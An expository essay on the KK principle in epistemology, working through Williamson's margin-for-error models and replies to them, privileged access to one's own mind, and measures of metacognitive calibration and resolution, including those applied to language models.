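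Williamson's smallest example has three worlds, *x*, *y* and *z*, in a row. One cannot tell neighbouring worlds apart, but one can tell *x* from *z*. Eyesight often produces this pattern. In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson imagines a long line of people in the distance, arranged from tallest to shortest. Any two neighbours look the same height, yet the first person is obviously taller than the last.

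Let *p* be the proposition that one is not in *z*, which is true in *x* and *y*.

| World one is in | Worlds possible for all one knows | Does one know *p*? | Does one know that one knows *p*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | *x*, *y* | Yes | No |
| *y* | *x*, *y*, *z* | No | No |
| *z* | *y*, *z* | No | No |

In *x*, one knows *p* because *p* is true in both *x* and *y*, the only cases one cannot rule out. But in *y*, one would not know *p*, because one could not rule out *z*, where *p* is false. Since one cannot rule out *y* when in *x*, one does not know in *x* that one knows *p*, and the KK principle fails.

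It fails because the relation is not transitive. A transitive relation that links one thing to a second, and the second to a third, also links the first to the third. "Taller than" is transitive, but "looks the same height as" is not. In these models, KK fails exactly when "possible for all one knows" is not transitive, and the proof is short:

- **If the relation is not transitive, KK fails.** There are worlds *w*, *v* and *u* such that *v* is possible from *w*, and *u* from *v*, but *u* is not possible from *w*. Let *q* be true in just the worlds that are possible from *w*. One knows *q* in *w*. One does not know it in *v*, because *u* is possible from there and *q* is false in *u*. Since *v* is possible from *w*, one does not know in *w* that one knows *q*.
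- **If the relation is transitive, KK holds.** Suppose one knows *q* in *w*. Any world that is possible from a world possible from *w* is also possible from *w* itself, so *q* is true there. One therefore knows *q* in every world that is possible from *w*, and so in *w* one knows that one knows it.

Williamson then adds probabilities. If all the worlds are equally likely before any evidence, the evidential probability of a proposition is the proportion of still-possible worlds in which it is true. In *x*, the probability of *p* is 1, but the probability that one knows *p* is only 1/2. Replacing *y* with 99 worlds just like it lowers the probability that one knows *p* to 1/100, and other numbers of copies can give any fraction between 0 and 1.

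These models unrealistically imply that people know every logical consequence of what they know. Williamson thinks this is harmless here, because if even a perfect logician can know something without knowing that she knows it, the rest of us presumably can too.

### The unmarked clock

We can learn about people from a model only if some real situation fits it. Williamson's candidate is a woman looking from across a room at a clock with one hand and no marks on its face. Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, give the hand 60 possible positions and use a margin for error of 5. When the hand is at 20, the strongest thing the woman knows about its position is that it is somewhere from 15 to 25.

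For all she knows, then, the hand could be at any of 11 positions. She would know that it is between 15 and 25 only if it were at 20. If it were at 21, she could not rule out 26, and if it were at 19, she could not rule out 14. So the probability on her evidence that she knows this is 1/11, or about 9%, although she does know it.

With a margin of *h* positions, the probability is 1/(2*h* + 1). Dividing the face more finely lowers the probability, because the same eyesight then leaves more positions open. With 3,600 positions instead of 60, the margin becomes 300 and the probability 1/601, which is less than 0.2%. Still finer divisions bring it as close to zero as one likes. The woman can even know that the probability is low, since on the 60-position clock it is at most 1/11 wherever the hand is.

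The effect is greatest for the most precise thing she knows. With the hand at 20, she also knows several vaguer things, and the same model gives these probabilities that she knows them:

| What she knows | Hand positions at which she would know it | Probability that she knows it |
|---|---|---|
| The hand is between 15 and 25 | 20 only | 1/11 (9%) |
| The hand is between 14 and 26 | 19 to 21 | 3/11 (27%) |
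| The hand is between 12 and 28 | 17 to 23 | 7/11 (64%) |
| The hand is between 10 and 30 | 15 to 25 | 1 |

She knows that she knows the last of these. Improbable knowing is therefore much less of a problem for someone who leaves a generous margin for error than for someone who wants to claim everything she knows.

Raising the standard for knowledge does not remove the problem. A stricter standard widens the margin and so lowers the probability further, unless the standard is so strict that she learns nothing by looking. Whether her evidence is the same as her knowledge also makes little difference. As long as her evidence leaves several positions open, there is only one at which she would know the strongest thing she now knows.

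One might object that she can know exactly where the hand is by looking at it and thinking "it is *there*". Dutant and Rosenkranz answer by giving her a second clock to hold, with 60 marks on it. She still lacks knowledge of the hand's position in the sense that she cannot say which of these marks matches the hand on the wall.

Improbable knowing also complicates decisions. In an example of Williamson's, it is rational for Hamlet to do something if and only if he knows a certain fact. Hamlet does know it, but his evidence makes it almost certain that he doesn't. Williamson concludes that it is rational for Hamlet to act, and that if he fails to, his misleading evidence excuses the failure but doesn't justify it. This conclusion is consistent, but it doesn't help Hamlet, who has to decide on the evidence he has.

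### Not knowing how well one sees

The simple clock model assumes that the woman knows exactly how large her margin for error is, which nobody does. Suppose that, for all she knows, it is 5 or a little smaller or larger. If it is larger, then wherever the hand is, she doesn't know that it is between 15 and 25, because the range she can't rule out is always wider than that. If her margin is exactly 5, she knows this only when the hand is at 20, as before. If her margin is smaller, she may know it at several positions.

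Williamson assumes that her margin is as likely to be smaller than its actual value as to be larger. If each of these probabilities is *s*, and the probability that the margin equals its actual value is *e*, then 2*s* + *e* = 1. The larger margins contribute nothing to the probability that she knows, the actual margin contributes less than *e*/2, and the smaller ones contribute at most *s*. The total is therefore less than *s* + *e*/2, which is 1/2. So even when the margin is uncertain, she can know something that, on her evidence, she probably doesn't know.

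The probability is usually far below that limit. Suppose margins of 4, 5 and 6 are equally likely, whatever the hand's position. That makes 33 combinations of margin and position. She knows that the hand is between 15 and 25 in three combinations with a margin of 4 and in one with a margin of 5, so the probability is 4/33, or 12%, instead of 9%.

Dutant and Rosenkranz find a different fault in the model, which concerns the positions that the woman knows she cannot rule out. If the hand is at 20 and the margin is 5, she cannot rule out 21. But for all she knows the hand is at 15, and if it were, she could rule out 21. So she does not know that she cannot rule out 21. The same reasoning works for every position except 20, so the true position is the only one she can know she cannot rule out. This is implausible, because someone peering at a distant clock can surely know that she cannot rule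 out either 19 or 20. If the model is wrong about this, we might also distrust its result that KK fails.

Making the margin uncertain does not help, because it only adds possibilities, so she knows even less about what she has failed to rule out. Dutant and Rosenkranz instead propose that the margin widens as the hand gets further from where she would see it best. Suppose she would see it best at 20. If the hand is at 20, she knows that it is between 15 and 25, but if it is at 25, she knows only that it is between 10 and 30. She could not rule out 19 or 20 in any of the possibilities open to her, so she can know that she hasn't ruled them out.

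KK still fails in this model. With the hand at 20, she knows that it is between 15 and 25. But for all she knows, it is at 25, in which case she would know less. Dutant and Rosenkranz also point out that some of their models have the same structure as one Williamson had already proposed for other reasons. In that model, the hand has an apparent position as well as a real one. The viewer knows exactly where the hand appears to be, and the further this is from its real position, the less she knows about its real position. When the two positions match, the probability that she knows the strongest thing she knows about the hand is still 1/(2*h* + 1). The objection therefore counts against the simplest clock model but not against Williamson's conclusion.

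Williamson has since given a more general answer to the suspicion that the failure of KK is a product of oversimplified models. He lets the worlds differ in any way at all, including in how well the viewer sees, and assumes only a few things:

- No position of the hand is special, so that turning the whole situation around the dial, including the viewer's biases, changes nothing about how much she knows.
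- If she cannot detect a turn of a certain size, she cannot detect a smaller one.
- She can rule out at least one position.
- She cannot detect some very small turn of the whole situation.

If "possible for all one knows" were transitive, a position she has ruled out would be possible for all she knows, because enough undetectable turns would bring the hand there. This is a contradiction, so the relation is not transitive and KK fails. The last assumption does not hold for a viewer who knows exactly how the clock appears to her, since she would notice any change in its appearance. Williamson doubts that anyone's introspection is that good, and in his model of appearance and reality, KK fails even for such a viewer.

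### Twenty checked facts

Improbable knowing can also arise when someone combines many things she knows. Suppose a historian has carefully checked 20 claims, all true. By ordinary standards she knows each one, and it seems she can also come to know their conjunction by deduction. Yet she knows from experience that careful checking sometimes misses mistakes, and with enough claims, at least one is very likely to be wrong. Many philosophers conclude that she knows each one individually but not the conjunction, and so that deduction from known premises does not always give knowledge.

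Williamson offers another explanation. In his model, the historian's situation with respect to each fact has a value from 0 to 2*k*, and the fact is true if the value is above 0. She cannot detect differences of up to *k*, so she knows the fact only if the value is above *k*. Let *k* be 9, and let all 20 values be 18, the highest possible. For each fact, the values from 9 to 18 are possible for all she knows, and she would know the fact at nine of these ten. The probability that she knows it is therefore 9/10. The facts are independent, so the probability that she knows all 20 is

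(9/10)²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The historian in fact knows all 20 facts, so in the model she also knows their conjunction, but she doesn't know that she knows any of them. Williamson suggests that we are reluctant to credit people with knowledge when their own evidence makes it likely that they lack it. On this account, we credit her with knowing each fact, which she has a 90% chance of knowing on her evidence, but not the conjunction, for which the chance is 12%.

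The model assumes that deduction always extends knowledge, so it cannot show that this is true. Williamson uses it only to show that a defender of deduction should expect cases that *look* like counterexamples. Someone who thinks that so much accumulated risk of error rules out knowledge can still deny that the historian knows the conjunction.

### Finding out what one knows by thinking about the world

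Hintikka defended KK, but for an especially demanding kind of knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant knowledge based on evidence so conclusive that no further inquiry could give one a reason to stop believing. Such evidence must rule out the possibility that one does not know, since discovering that one did not know would be a reason to stop believing. Hintikka accepted that everyday knowledge may be different.

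More recent defenders want KK to hold for ordinary knowledge, even if reliabilists, who are externalists, are right that a true belief is knowledge when a reliable process produced it. But KK seems unlikely to hold if reliabilism is true. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, illustrate the difficulty with a man who judges the height of trees by eye and can be wrong by up to 5 inches. Looking at a 100-inch tree, he knows that it is at least 95 inches tall. If it had been 98 inches tall, he might easily have had the same true belief without knowing it to be true. So if he believes that he *knows* the tree is at least 95 inches tall, he could easily have been wrong.

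Das and Salow reply by asking how people find out what they know. Someone packing for a holiday may wonder whether she needs her address book to write postcards. She recalls where each of her friends lives and concludes that she knows all the addresses. She does this by thinking about her friends rather than her own mind. Das and Salow describe her as following the rule "If *p*, believe that you know that *p*". Someone *follows* the rule only if she starts from something she knows. If she merely believes it, she is only *trying* to follow the rule. So anyone who follows the rule ends up with a true belief about what she knows.

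Whether that belief is safe depends on which other beliefs we compare it with. Das and Salow accept the usual view that only beliefs formed on the same basis count. If the basis is *following* the rule, the man's belief that he knows is safe. If the tree had been 98 inches tall, he would only have been trying to follow the rule, so his mistaken belief would have had a different basis. If the basis is *trying to follow* the rule, his belief is unsafe, because the mistaken belief would have had the same basis.

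Das and Salow choose the first option because of how ordinary deduction works. Suppose a woman sees a sheep in a field and infers that there is a sheep or a cow in it. The sheep had nearly escaped. If it had, someone would have kept her from looking and told her, falsely, that there was a sheep in the field, and she would have drawn the same conclusion from a false belief. If the basis of her conclusion were only *trying* to follow a rule of deduction, this near miss would make the conclusion unsafe, although she plainly knows it. They think we should treat the rule about knowledge like rules of deduction.

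One could instead say that the basis is trying to follow the rule *from a belief gained by sight*. This would protect the woman's deduction without saving KK. Das and Salow reject it because they think a belief's basis should help explain why the belief is true. The woman's conclusion is true because she deduced it from something she knew, whether or not she knew it by sight.

Williamson replies that "formed on the same basis" is a transitive relation, and that relying on it tacitly assumes KK. In the clock case, a belief formed when the hand is one degree away should count for comparison, but one formed when it is 180 degrees away should not. Yet if one degree never changes the basis, 180 steps of one degree don't change it either. He thinks we should instead compare beliefs formed in *similar* ways. Similarity is not transitive, so the argument for KK no longer works.

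Williamson's argument about the distant tree raises another difficulty. Suppose the man knows that his eyes can be off by 5 inches. He then knows that he can know the tree is at least 95 inches tall only if it is at least 100. If he also knows that he knows it is at least 95, he can deduce that it is at least 100, which he couldn't tell by looking. Repeating the deduction eventually leads him to conclude that the tree is taller than it is.

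In *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, Égré (2006) stops the repetition by distinguishing knowledge by sight from knowledge by reflection. The margin of 5 inches applies to what the man knows by sight. His conclusion that the tree is at least 100 inches tall comes from reflection, so he cannot use it to start the deduction again. But Égré's account still allows the first step, and even that seems too much, because it would let someone with poor eyesight measure a tree more exactly by thinking about how poor his eyesight is.

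Even if Das and Salow are right, their version of KK does little to help people judge what they know. Anyone can try to follow their rule, and doing so leads people to conclude that they know whatever they believe. N.N., who believes that Lincoln is still President, will conclude that he knows it. Das and Salow acknowledge that people may have no reliable way to tell *whether* they know something, with the answer "yes" when they do and "no" when they don't. They defend only the claim that people who know something can find out that they know it.

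### A thousand coins

Another argument against KK does not depend on limited eyesight. Goodman and Salow (2017), in *Taking a chance on KK*, find it in a puzzle that Goodman had published with Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne. A thousand fair coins lie in a row. Someone will flip them in order, stopping as soon as one lands heads. Unless we are sceptics about the future, we should accept that you can know nobody will flip the last coin, because that would take 999 tails in a row. So there must be a first coin that you know nobody will flip, say the 21st. You then know that the 20th won't land tails, because if it did, someone would flip the 21st. But you don't know that nobody will flip the 20th.

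One plausible principle is that if someone is in fact going to flip a fair coin, you do not know that it won't land tails. Suppose that you know this principle and that KK is true. You know that the 20th coin won't land tails, so by KK you can know that you know this. By the principle, you could not know it if someone were going to flip that coin. You can therefore deduce that nobody will flip the 20th coin, which contradicts the assumption that the 21st is the first coin you know won't be flipped. We have to give up KK, the principle about coins, or our knowledge of the future.

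Goodman and Salow first try a weaker principle, on which you fail to know that a coin won't land tails only when it is about to be flipped. You might know at the start that the 20th coin won't land tails, then lose this knowledge after 19 tails. This works if you are watching. But suppose the first coin lands heads, the experiment ends, and nobody tells you. When the 20th flip would have been due, you still know that the 20th coin won't land tails. By KK you could know that you still know this, and so work out that nobody is about to flip it. You would then have learnt something about the outcome without receiving any news.

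Their final defence of KK starts by comparing how normal different outcomes are. For example, a long run of tails is less normal than a short one. We are entitled to ignore possibilities that are far less normal than others our evidence allows. A belief formed on this basis is knowledge if it is true in every case that is compatible with our evidence and at least as normal as the actual case. The relation "at least as normal as" is transitive, and KK holds in the resulting model.

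Goodman and Salow accept that a defender of KK must give up the idea that a real chance of being wrong is in itself a barrier to knowledge. Suppose the first 19 coins land tails while you are not watching. According to the model, you know that the 20th won't land tails even as someone is about to flip it, when the chance of tails is one half. (If you had been watching, you would have lost this knowledge.) They also show that KK fails in a slightly different model of normality, so thinking about knowledge in terms of normality does not settle whether KK holds.

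Daniel Greco and Robert Stalnaker also defend KK by appealing to normal conditions. On their view, someone looking at a clock is in a state that, when conditions are normal, carries information about the hand. Williamson objects that their argument requires whatever is normally the case to be *normally* normally the case. But when it had only just become normal for women to vote, it was not yet normal for this to be normal. In *Higher order ignorance inside the margins* (2019), Sam Carter makes a similar objection to Greco and argues that a weaker and more plausible version of his view produces new counterexamples to KK.

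### "It's raining, but I may not know that it is"

The most intuitive evidence for KK comes from what people can sensibly say. Das and Salow point out that it is odd to say that it is raining while refusing to take a stance on whether one knows that it is. If KK is false, this seems to be just what a perfectly rational person should say when she knows that it is raining but is not in a position to know that she knows. KK rules out such cases, because it implies that anyone who knows that it is raining can also find out that she knows it. Das and Salow do not think the oddity settles the matter, because other philosophers have explained it without KK.

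*Abominable KK Failures* (2019), by Kevin Dorst, adds a stranger sentence, "If I don't know it, it's raining." Nobody would say this, but denying KK seems to imply that one could know it. In the three-world example, someone in *x* knows *p*, and the only possibility left open in which she doesn't know *p* is *y*. Since *p* is true in *y*, she seems to know that if she doesn't know *p*, *p* is true. Defenders of KK avoid this result because, on their view, anyone who knows *p* can rule out not knowing it. Hewson and Kirkpatrick (2022) reply that whether people who deny KK can also avoid it depends heavily on which theory of "if" is correct.

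Williamson's view allows one explanation of why these sentences sound wrong. He holds that someone who does not know that she knows a thing has no warrant to assert that she knows it. Her doubt about whether she knows it can then lead her to doubt the thing itself. This would explain why a person who wonders aloud whether she knows that it is raining seems to be taking back her claim that it is.

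Williamson also has to deal with sentences that deny knowledge outright. When the hand is at 20, the woman looking at the clock has evidence that makes the probability of "the hand is between 15 and 25 and I don't know that it is" 10/11. Williamson agrees that she could not plausibly be justified in believing this, and concludes that a high probability short of 1 is not enough to justify belief.

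What people say can also count against KK. Hawthorne and Goldstein (2024), in *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, imagine a man named Dudley who says that he knows something but does not have 100 levels of knowledge about it. (The first level is knowing it, the second is knowing that he knows it, and so on.) If KK were true in its simplest form, Dudley would know that he has all 100 levels, so he would not deny it. A defender can adopt the weaker version of KK, on which Dudley is only in a position to know this and has failed to notice.

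The surprise examination paradox gives another reason to doubt that people have so many levels. A teacher announces that there will be an unexpected exam next term. Her pupils argue that it cannot be on the last day, because by the evening before they would be expecting it. The same reasoning then rules out the second-to-last day, and so on back to the start of term. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each step requires the pupils to know that the previous step works, so they need more levels of knowledge the further back they go. If they have only a few levels, they can rule out the last day or two but not the whole term, which seems right.

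Salow argues in *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge* that each extra level of knowing that one knows does not require better knowledge, because someone can go from a single level to any number of them without her knowledge of the original fact improving. If he is right, a person who knows something but cannot tell that she knows it may know it just as well as a person who can.

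## What reliable self-assessment requires

Williamson uses the example of a cold morning to argue that at some moment a woman feels cold without being in a position to know it. It does not follow that she is ever mistaken about how she feels, because she may have no opinion at that moment. If Williamson is right, how much self-knowledge people can keep depends largely on this difference between not knowing a fact about one's own mind and being wrong about it.

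### Authority and availability

Merlo (in *Self-Knowledge and Knowledge a Priori*, 2026) uses the gap to defend privileged access, the idea that people can learn about their own minds in a way that outsiders lack or that is better than theirs. He splits this idea into *authority*, the claim that a person's beliefs about her own mental states are sound, and *availability*, the claim that she can know those states. Both claims cover only rational people who have the relevant concepts and whose judgment is working normally. Merlo leaves open whether a "sound" belief has to be true, justified or knowledge.

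People rely on both authority and availability in everyday life. If a woman says she is in pain, others rely on her authority and believe her unless they suspect she is lying. If they want to find out whether she is in pain, they rely on availability by asking her and expecting her to know. They don't rely on either when she gives her opinion about a stranger's pain.

Williamson's argument does not undermine authority. As the morning warms up, the woman in his example may stop believing that she feels cold before she starts believing that she doesn't, and the moment when she cannot know may fall in between. Merlo thinks a rational person might well suspend judgment there. The woman has to attend constantly to how she feels, but she can do that without deciding whether she feels cold. Williamson could stipulate that she always has an opinion, but his argument would then apply only to people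 who never suspend judgment.

The argument threatens availability only in what Merlo calls its rigid form. Rigid availability means that there are particular mental states, such as feeling cold, that one can know about whenever they occur. Flexible availability means that at every moment one can know about *some* of one's mental states, though which ones may change. Similarly, a town can have some shop open at every hour even if every shop closes at some point. Luminosity is a rigid form of availability, which is why Williamson's image of a home suits it. Merlo replaces the home with a "halo" that moves with the person.

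A halo is of little value if it contains only the knowledge that one feels *something*. Merlo therefore proposes that people can always give a satisfactory answer about every aspect of their mental lives. By an aspect, he means something that corresponds to an open question that might interest a psychologist, such as "How cold do you feel?" or "What do you want to do about the cheese in the fridge?" He compares a person to the owner of a very good weather station, who can answer questions about every aspect of the weather without knowing every exact fact. She may know that the wind speed is between 12.3 and 12.5 miles per hour but not that it is 12.43.

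According to Merlo, when the woman cannot know that she feels cold, she may still know that she feels *barely* cold, which is a good answer to "How cold do you feel?" The example needs changing, because feeling barely cold implies feeling cold. If she knew that she felt barely cold, she could deduce that she felt cold, which she is supposed to be unable to know. She needs an answer that would be true whether she felt barely cold or not quite cold, such as "I'm somewhere near the point where cold begins". Merlo's proposal still holds, because this is a satisfactory answer to "How cold do you feel?", though it does not answer "Do you feel cold?"

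Merlo accepts that people almost never know their exact mental state, because the slightest change in how they feel would make an exact description of it false. He does not think this matters for privileged access, and compares it to a painting, which can be in full view even though nobody can see its atoms. He also says he has argued only that his form of availability is compatible with Williamson's argument, not that it is true.

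### Other ways to retreat

Other philosophers have tried to keep availability rigid by restricting it to favourable circumstances. Merlo discusses three versions:

- **Clear examples.** Earl Conee suggests that one can know one is in a mental state whenever one's case is an exemplary instance of it. Merlo objects that an exact mental state has no better and worse instances. Every instance is exemplary, so exact states would be luminous after all. If Conee's claim covers only broad states, such as feeling cold, it avoids this result but becomes too weak, since people can surely know that they feel cold when they are only moderately cold.
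- **Determinate cases.** John Hawthorne's version is that one can know one is in a state whenever one is *determinately* in it, and so not in a vague borderline case. A precise condition has no borderline cases. If we could measure coldness, having more than exactly 100 units of it would therefore be luminous. Anyone who accepts both this version and Williamson's conclusion must deny that there are any precise mental conditions, apart from trivial ones.
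- **Cases far from the edge.** Keith DeRose requires that the state be "not even close" to not obtaining. If "close" has a fixed meaning, this has the same faults as Conee's version. If it means close by the standard that matters for knowledge, then the claim is only that someone who is confident of being in a state, and whose confidence is safe from error, knows that she is in it. Merlo points out that this is a weak form of authority and says nothing about whether the state is available to be known.

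Merlo's own version faces an objection from philosophers who think that what a person ought to do or believe depends only on her mental states. This view usually appeals to them because they assume that people have access to those states and so can tell what is required of them. If some mental facts are out of reach, a person's obligations might depend on facts she cannot know. Merlo replies that obligations may depend only on the coarser facts within her halo. It would then be enough for her to know any set of facts that satisfactorily answers every question about her mind.

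This reply runs into trouble when feelings change gradually. Suppose a person ought to put on a coat when she feels very cold but not when she feels warm. Any two neighbouring degrees of cold share a satisfactory description, since "around here on the scale" is true of both. If her obligations depend on nothing finer than such a description, they must be the same at both degrees, and so at every degree from very cold to warm. We could block this conclusion by fixing a list of descriptions in advance and letting the obligation change where one description gives way to the next. But then a person near the change could not always tell which description was true of her, and the original objection would apply again. Merlo's halo gives people a lot of knowledge about themselves, but it does not guarantee that they can always tell what they ought to do.

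### Knowing when to keep quiet

A simple model can show how well someone might judge her own feelings without luminosity. Suppose coldness ranges from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and a person feels cold exactly when her coldness is above 0.5. Her inner reading of her coldness can be too high or too low by up to 0.05, with every error in that range equally likely.

If Ada's reading is above 0.55, she says that she feels cold. If it is below 0.45, she says that she doesn't, and otherwise she says nothing. She is never wrong, because her reading is off by at most 0.05. Her coldness must therefore be above 0.5 when she says that she feels cold, and below 0.5 when she says that she doesn't. Her reports are also safe, because no combination of coldness and reading could lead her to make a false one. The drawback is that she makes no report 10% of the time.

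Ben has the same readings but must always answer, so he says he feels cold whenever his reading is above 0.5. He can be wrong only if his actual coldness is within 0.05 of 0.5, which happens 10% of the time. If his coldness is a distance *t* from 0.5, his reading falls on the wrong side with probability (0.05 − *t*)/0.1. This probability falls steadily from one half at *t* = 0 to zero at *t* = 0.05, so it averages one quarter over that range. Ben is therefore wrong 2.5% of the time.

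Feeling cold is not luminous for either Ada or Ben. Suppose coldness is 0.52 and the reading is 0.53. Ada feels cold but keeps quiet. Ben correctly says that he feels cold, but he doesn't know it, because he would have said the same if his coldness had been 0.49 and his reading had still been 0.53. Ada has perfect authority in Merlo's sense, but she lacks rigid availability because she is silent on a tenth of the occasions when she feels cold.

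She could also have flexible availability. If she always reports her reading plus or minus 0.05 instead of answering yes or no, she never has to keep quiet and is still never wrong. With a reading of 0.53, she would say that her coldness is between 0.48 and 0.58.

Whether Ada should stay silent depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the band where she stays silent, Ben gives three right answers for every wrong one. Answering every question in that band is therefore better than answering none if a wrong answer does less than three times as much harm as a right answer does good. A patient deciding whether to mention a symptom should probably speak up. A pilot who is unsure whether she feels well enough to fly should treat her doubt as a reason to stay on the ground.

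Ada also doesn't need to know exactly how inaccurate her readings are. If they could in fact be off by up to 0.06 and she kept the same cutoffs, she would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

### Calibration and resolution

Staying silent discards information, because a reading of 0.54 is better evidence of feeling cold than a reading of 0.51. A third person, Cleo, gives the same answers as Ben but adds how confident she is. If her reading is 0.52, her coldness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.57, and 70% of that range is above 0.5, so she says that she feels cold and is 70% sure. When the reading is outside the band where Ada stays silent, Cleo is 100% sure.

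Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways, calibration and resolution. Cleo is perfectly calibrated. For example, 70% of the answers she gives with 70% confidence are true. Her resolution is also excellent, because her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones well. All her mistakes occur in the tenth of cases where she is less than certain.

A person can be perfectly calibrated with no resolution. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) gives the example of a weather forecaster who states the year's average chance of rain every day. Rain falls exactly as often as the forecasts imply, but they don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

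Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, illustrates the difference with two imaginary question-answering systems, here called Constant and Varied. Constant gives 90% confidence to every answer, and 90% of its answers are right. Varied is right only 80% of the time, but gives 95% confidence to its right answers and 60% to its wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration in machine learning is expected calibration error. To compute it, sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Constant has a single group with no gap, so its error is 0. Varied has two groups. Its 95% answers are all right, a gap of 0.05, and its 60% answers are all wrong, a gap of 0.60. Its error is therefore

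0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16

The usual measure of resolution is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Every comparison is a tie for Constant, so its AUROC is 0.5, the score for confidence that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Varied always has higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so its AUROC is a perfect 1.

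Suppose someone asks each system 100 questions and knows how its stated confidence relates to its accuracy. Constant gives her 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones that she cannot pick out. From Varied, she can accept the 80 answers with 95% confidence, all of which are right, and look up the other 20 elsewhere. If she has nowhere else to look, she can ignore those 20, and Varied is still the better source when a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

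However, the listener has to know how Varied uses its confidence numbers. If she takes them at face value and acts on anything above 50%, she will accept all 20 of Varied's mistakes. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a person is 100% confident of every right answer and 99% confident of every wrong one. That person's AUROC is perfect, but almost any listener would be badly misled.

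Miscalibration is the easier fault to correct from outside. Anyone with a record of Varied's answers can make it perfectly calibrated by replacing "95%" with "100%" and "60%" with "0%". Replacing Constant's number can't help in this way, because Constant gives the same number for right and wrong answers.

### What the measures hide

Expected calibration error does not measure resolution, and it also depends on how the answers are grouped. If we put all of Varied's answers into one group, their average confidence is 88% and 80% of them are right, so the error halves to 0.08.

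The Brier score, developed for weather forecasting in 1950, reflects both calibration and resolution. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The score also rewards honesty, because someone who thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right gets the best expected score by saying 70%. Expected calibration error lacks this property, since one can reduce it to zero by stating one's average accuracy every time.

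The Brier score divides into three parts. Let *w* be the share of answers that receive a given confidence *c*, let *a* be the share of those answers that are right, and let *A* be the share of all answers that are right. Summing over the levels of confidence,

Brier score = Σ*w*(*c* − *a*)² − Σ*w*(*a* − *A*)² + *A*(1 − *A*)

The first term measures miscalibration. Statisticians call it reliability, which is confusing because a higher value is worse. The second term, resolution, is large when accuracy varies widely across levels of confidence. Higher resolution reduces the score, and lower scores are better. The third term, uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy and is greatest when half the answers are right.

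| | Constant | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier reliability (miscalibration) | 0 | 0.074 |
| Brier resolution | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.074 |

Varied has the better score, despite being less accurate and worse calibrated, because its resolution is as high as its accuracy allows. But the total can mislead, because it also rewards accuracy. A system that was right 95% of the time and always reported 95% confidence would score 0.0475, better than Varied, even though its confidence would be as uninformative as Constant's. The score's three parts show this, but Cacioli (2026) notes in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that they do not separate sensitivity to one's own errors from a general bias towards high or low confidence.

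Bias of that kind doesn't affect AUROC, since raising every confidence by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. Its weakness is that it depends on how hard the questions are. Cleo's AUROC over the whole range of coldness is about 0.98, but it drops to 0.72 if we count only readings between 0.45 and 0.55. Her readings are just as accurate in that range and she uses them just as well, but she has fewer easy cases, where she is both certain and right.

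The same thing happens with people. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on existing data from experiments in which people chose between two options and rated their confidence. AUROC rose sharply as the task became easier in all three datasets he used to check this. If one person has a higher AUROC than another, it is therefore risky to conclude that she knows herself better, because she may simply be better at the task.

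Psychologists try to correct for this with a measure called meta-*d*′. It comes from signal detection theory, which models a choice between two options, such as whether a striped patch tilts left or right. Each patch produces internal evidence that varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with one average for left tilts and another for right tilts. The distance between these averages, in standard deviations, is called *d*′. For example, someone who correctly identifies 84% of the tilts in each direction has a *d*′ of about 2.

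An ideal judge would base her confidence on the same evidence as her choice, so she would be less confident when the evidence lay close to the dividing line. People's confidence ratings often separate right from wrong answers less well than an ideal judge's would. A person's meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ at which an ideal judge would have given the same ratings. If a person's meta-*d*′ is 1.4 and her actual *d*′ is 2, the ratio, known as the M-ratio, is 0.7. This means she has used roughly 70% of the information available for judging her own answers.

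Rahnev found that the M-ratio depended much less on how easy the task was, although it tended to fall slightly as the task got easier. The correction can matter, since Servajean and Servajean found that AUROC and the M-ratio ranked two language models, each doing a different task, in opposite orders. But the M-ratio is a poor guide to lasting differences between people. When Rahnev compared estimates from different days, each based on 400 judgments, their reliability was only 0.42, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. With 50 judgments it was 0.16.

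The M-ratio also assumes bell curves and a choice between two options, and these assumptions may not hold. In Cacioli's view, the ratio has no clear meaning for open questions such as "Who wrote this novel?", and forcing them into the two-option format brings it close to 1 whatever the quality of the confidence. Dayan adds that people sometimes have better information when they rate an answer than when they gave it, as when someone presses the wrong key and realises at once. In one of his simulations, a judge with good information of this kind had an M-ratio of 4.5. A ratio that high no longer indicates how much of the available information the judge used, because most of it arrived only after the choice.

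Dayan proposes measuring instead how much a person's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether she is right. Uncertainty here means entropy, which for a yes-or-no matter runs from 0 bits, when the answer is certain, to 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. The information in her confidence is

*H*(right) − *H*(right | confidence)

where *H*(right) is the uncertainty before one hears how confident she is, and *H*(right | confidence) is the average uncertainty afterwards. Constant's confidence carries no information. Varied's carries 0.72 bits, which is all the uncertainty there was.

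Real people do much worse than Varied. One participant in data that Dayan reanalysed judged the tilt of briefly flashed patches 998 times and was right 855 times. Dayan split her ratings into high and low confidence at the most informative cutoff. She was right on 415 of 420 high-confidence judgments (99%) and 440 of 578 low-confidence ones (76%). High confidence was therefore very informative, but she was usually right even when her confidence was low, so her ratings removed only 0.094 of the original 0.593 bits of uncertainty, or 16%.

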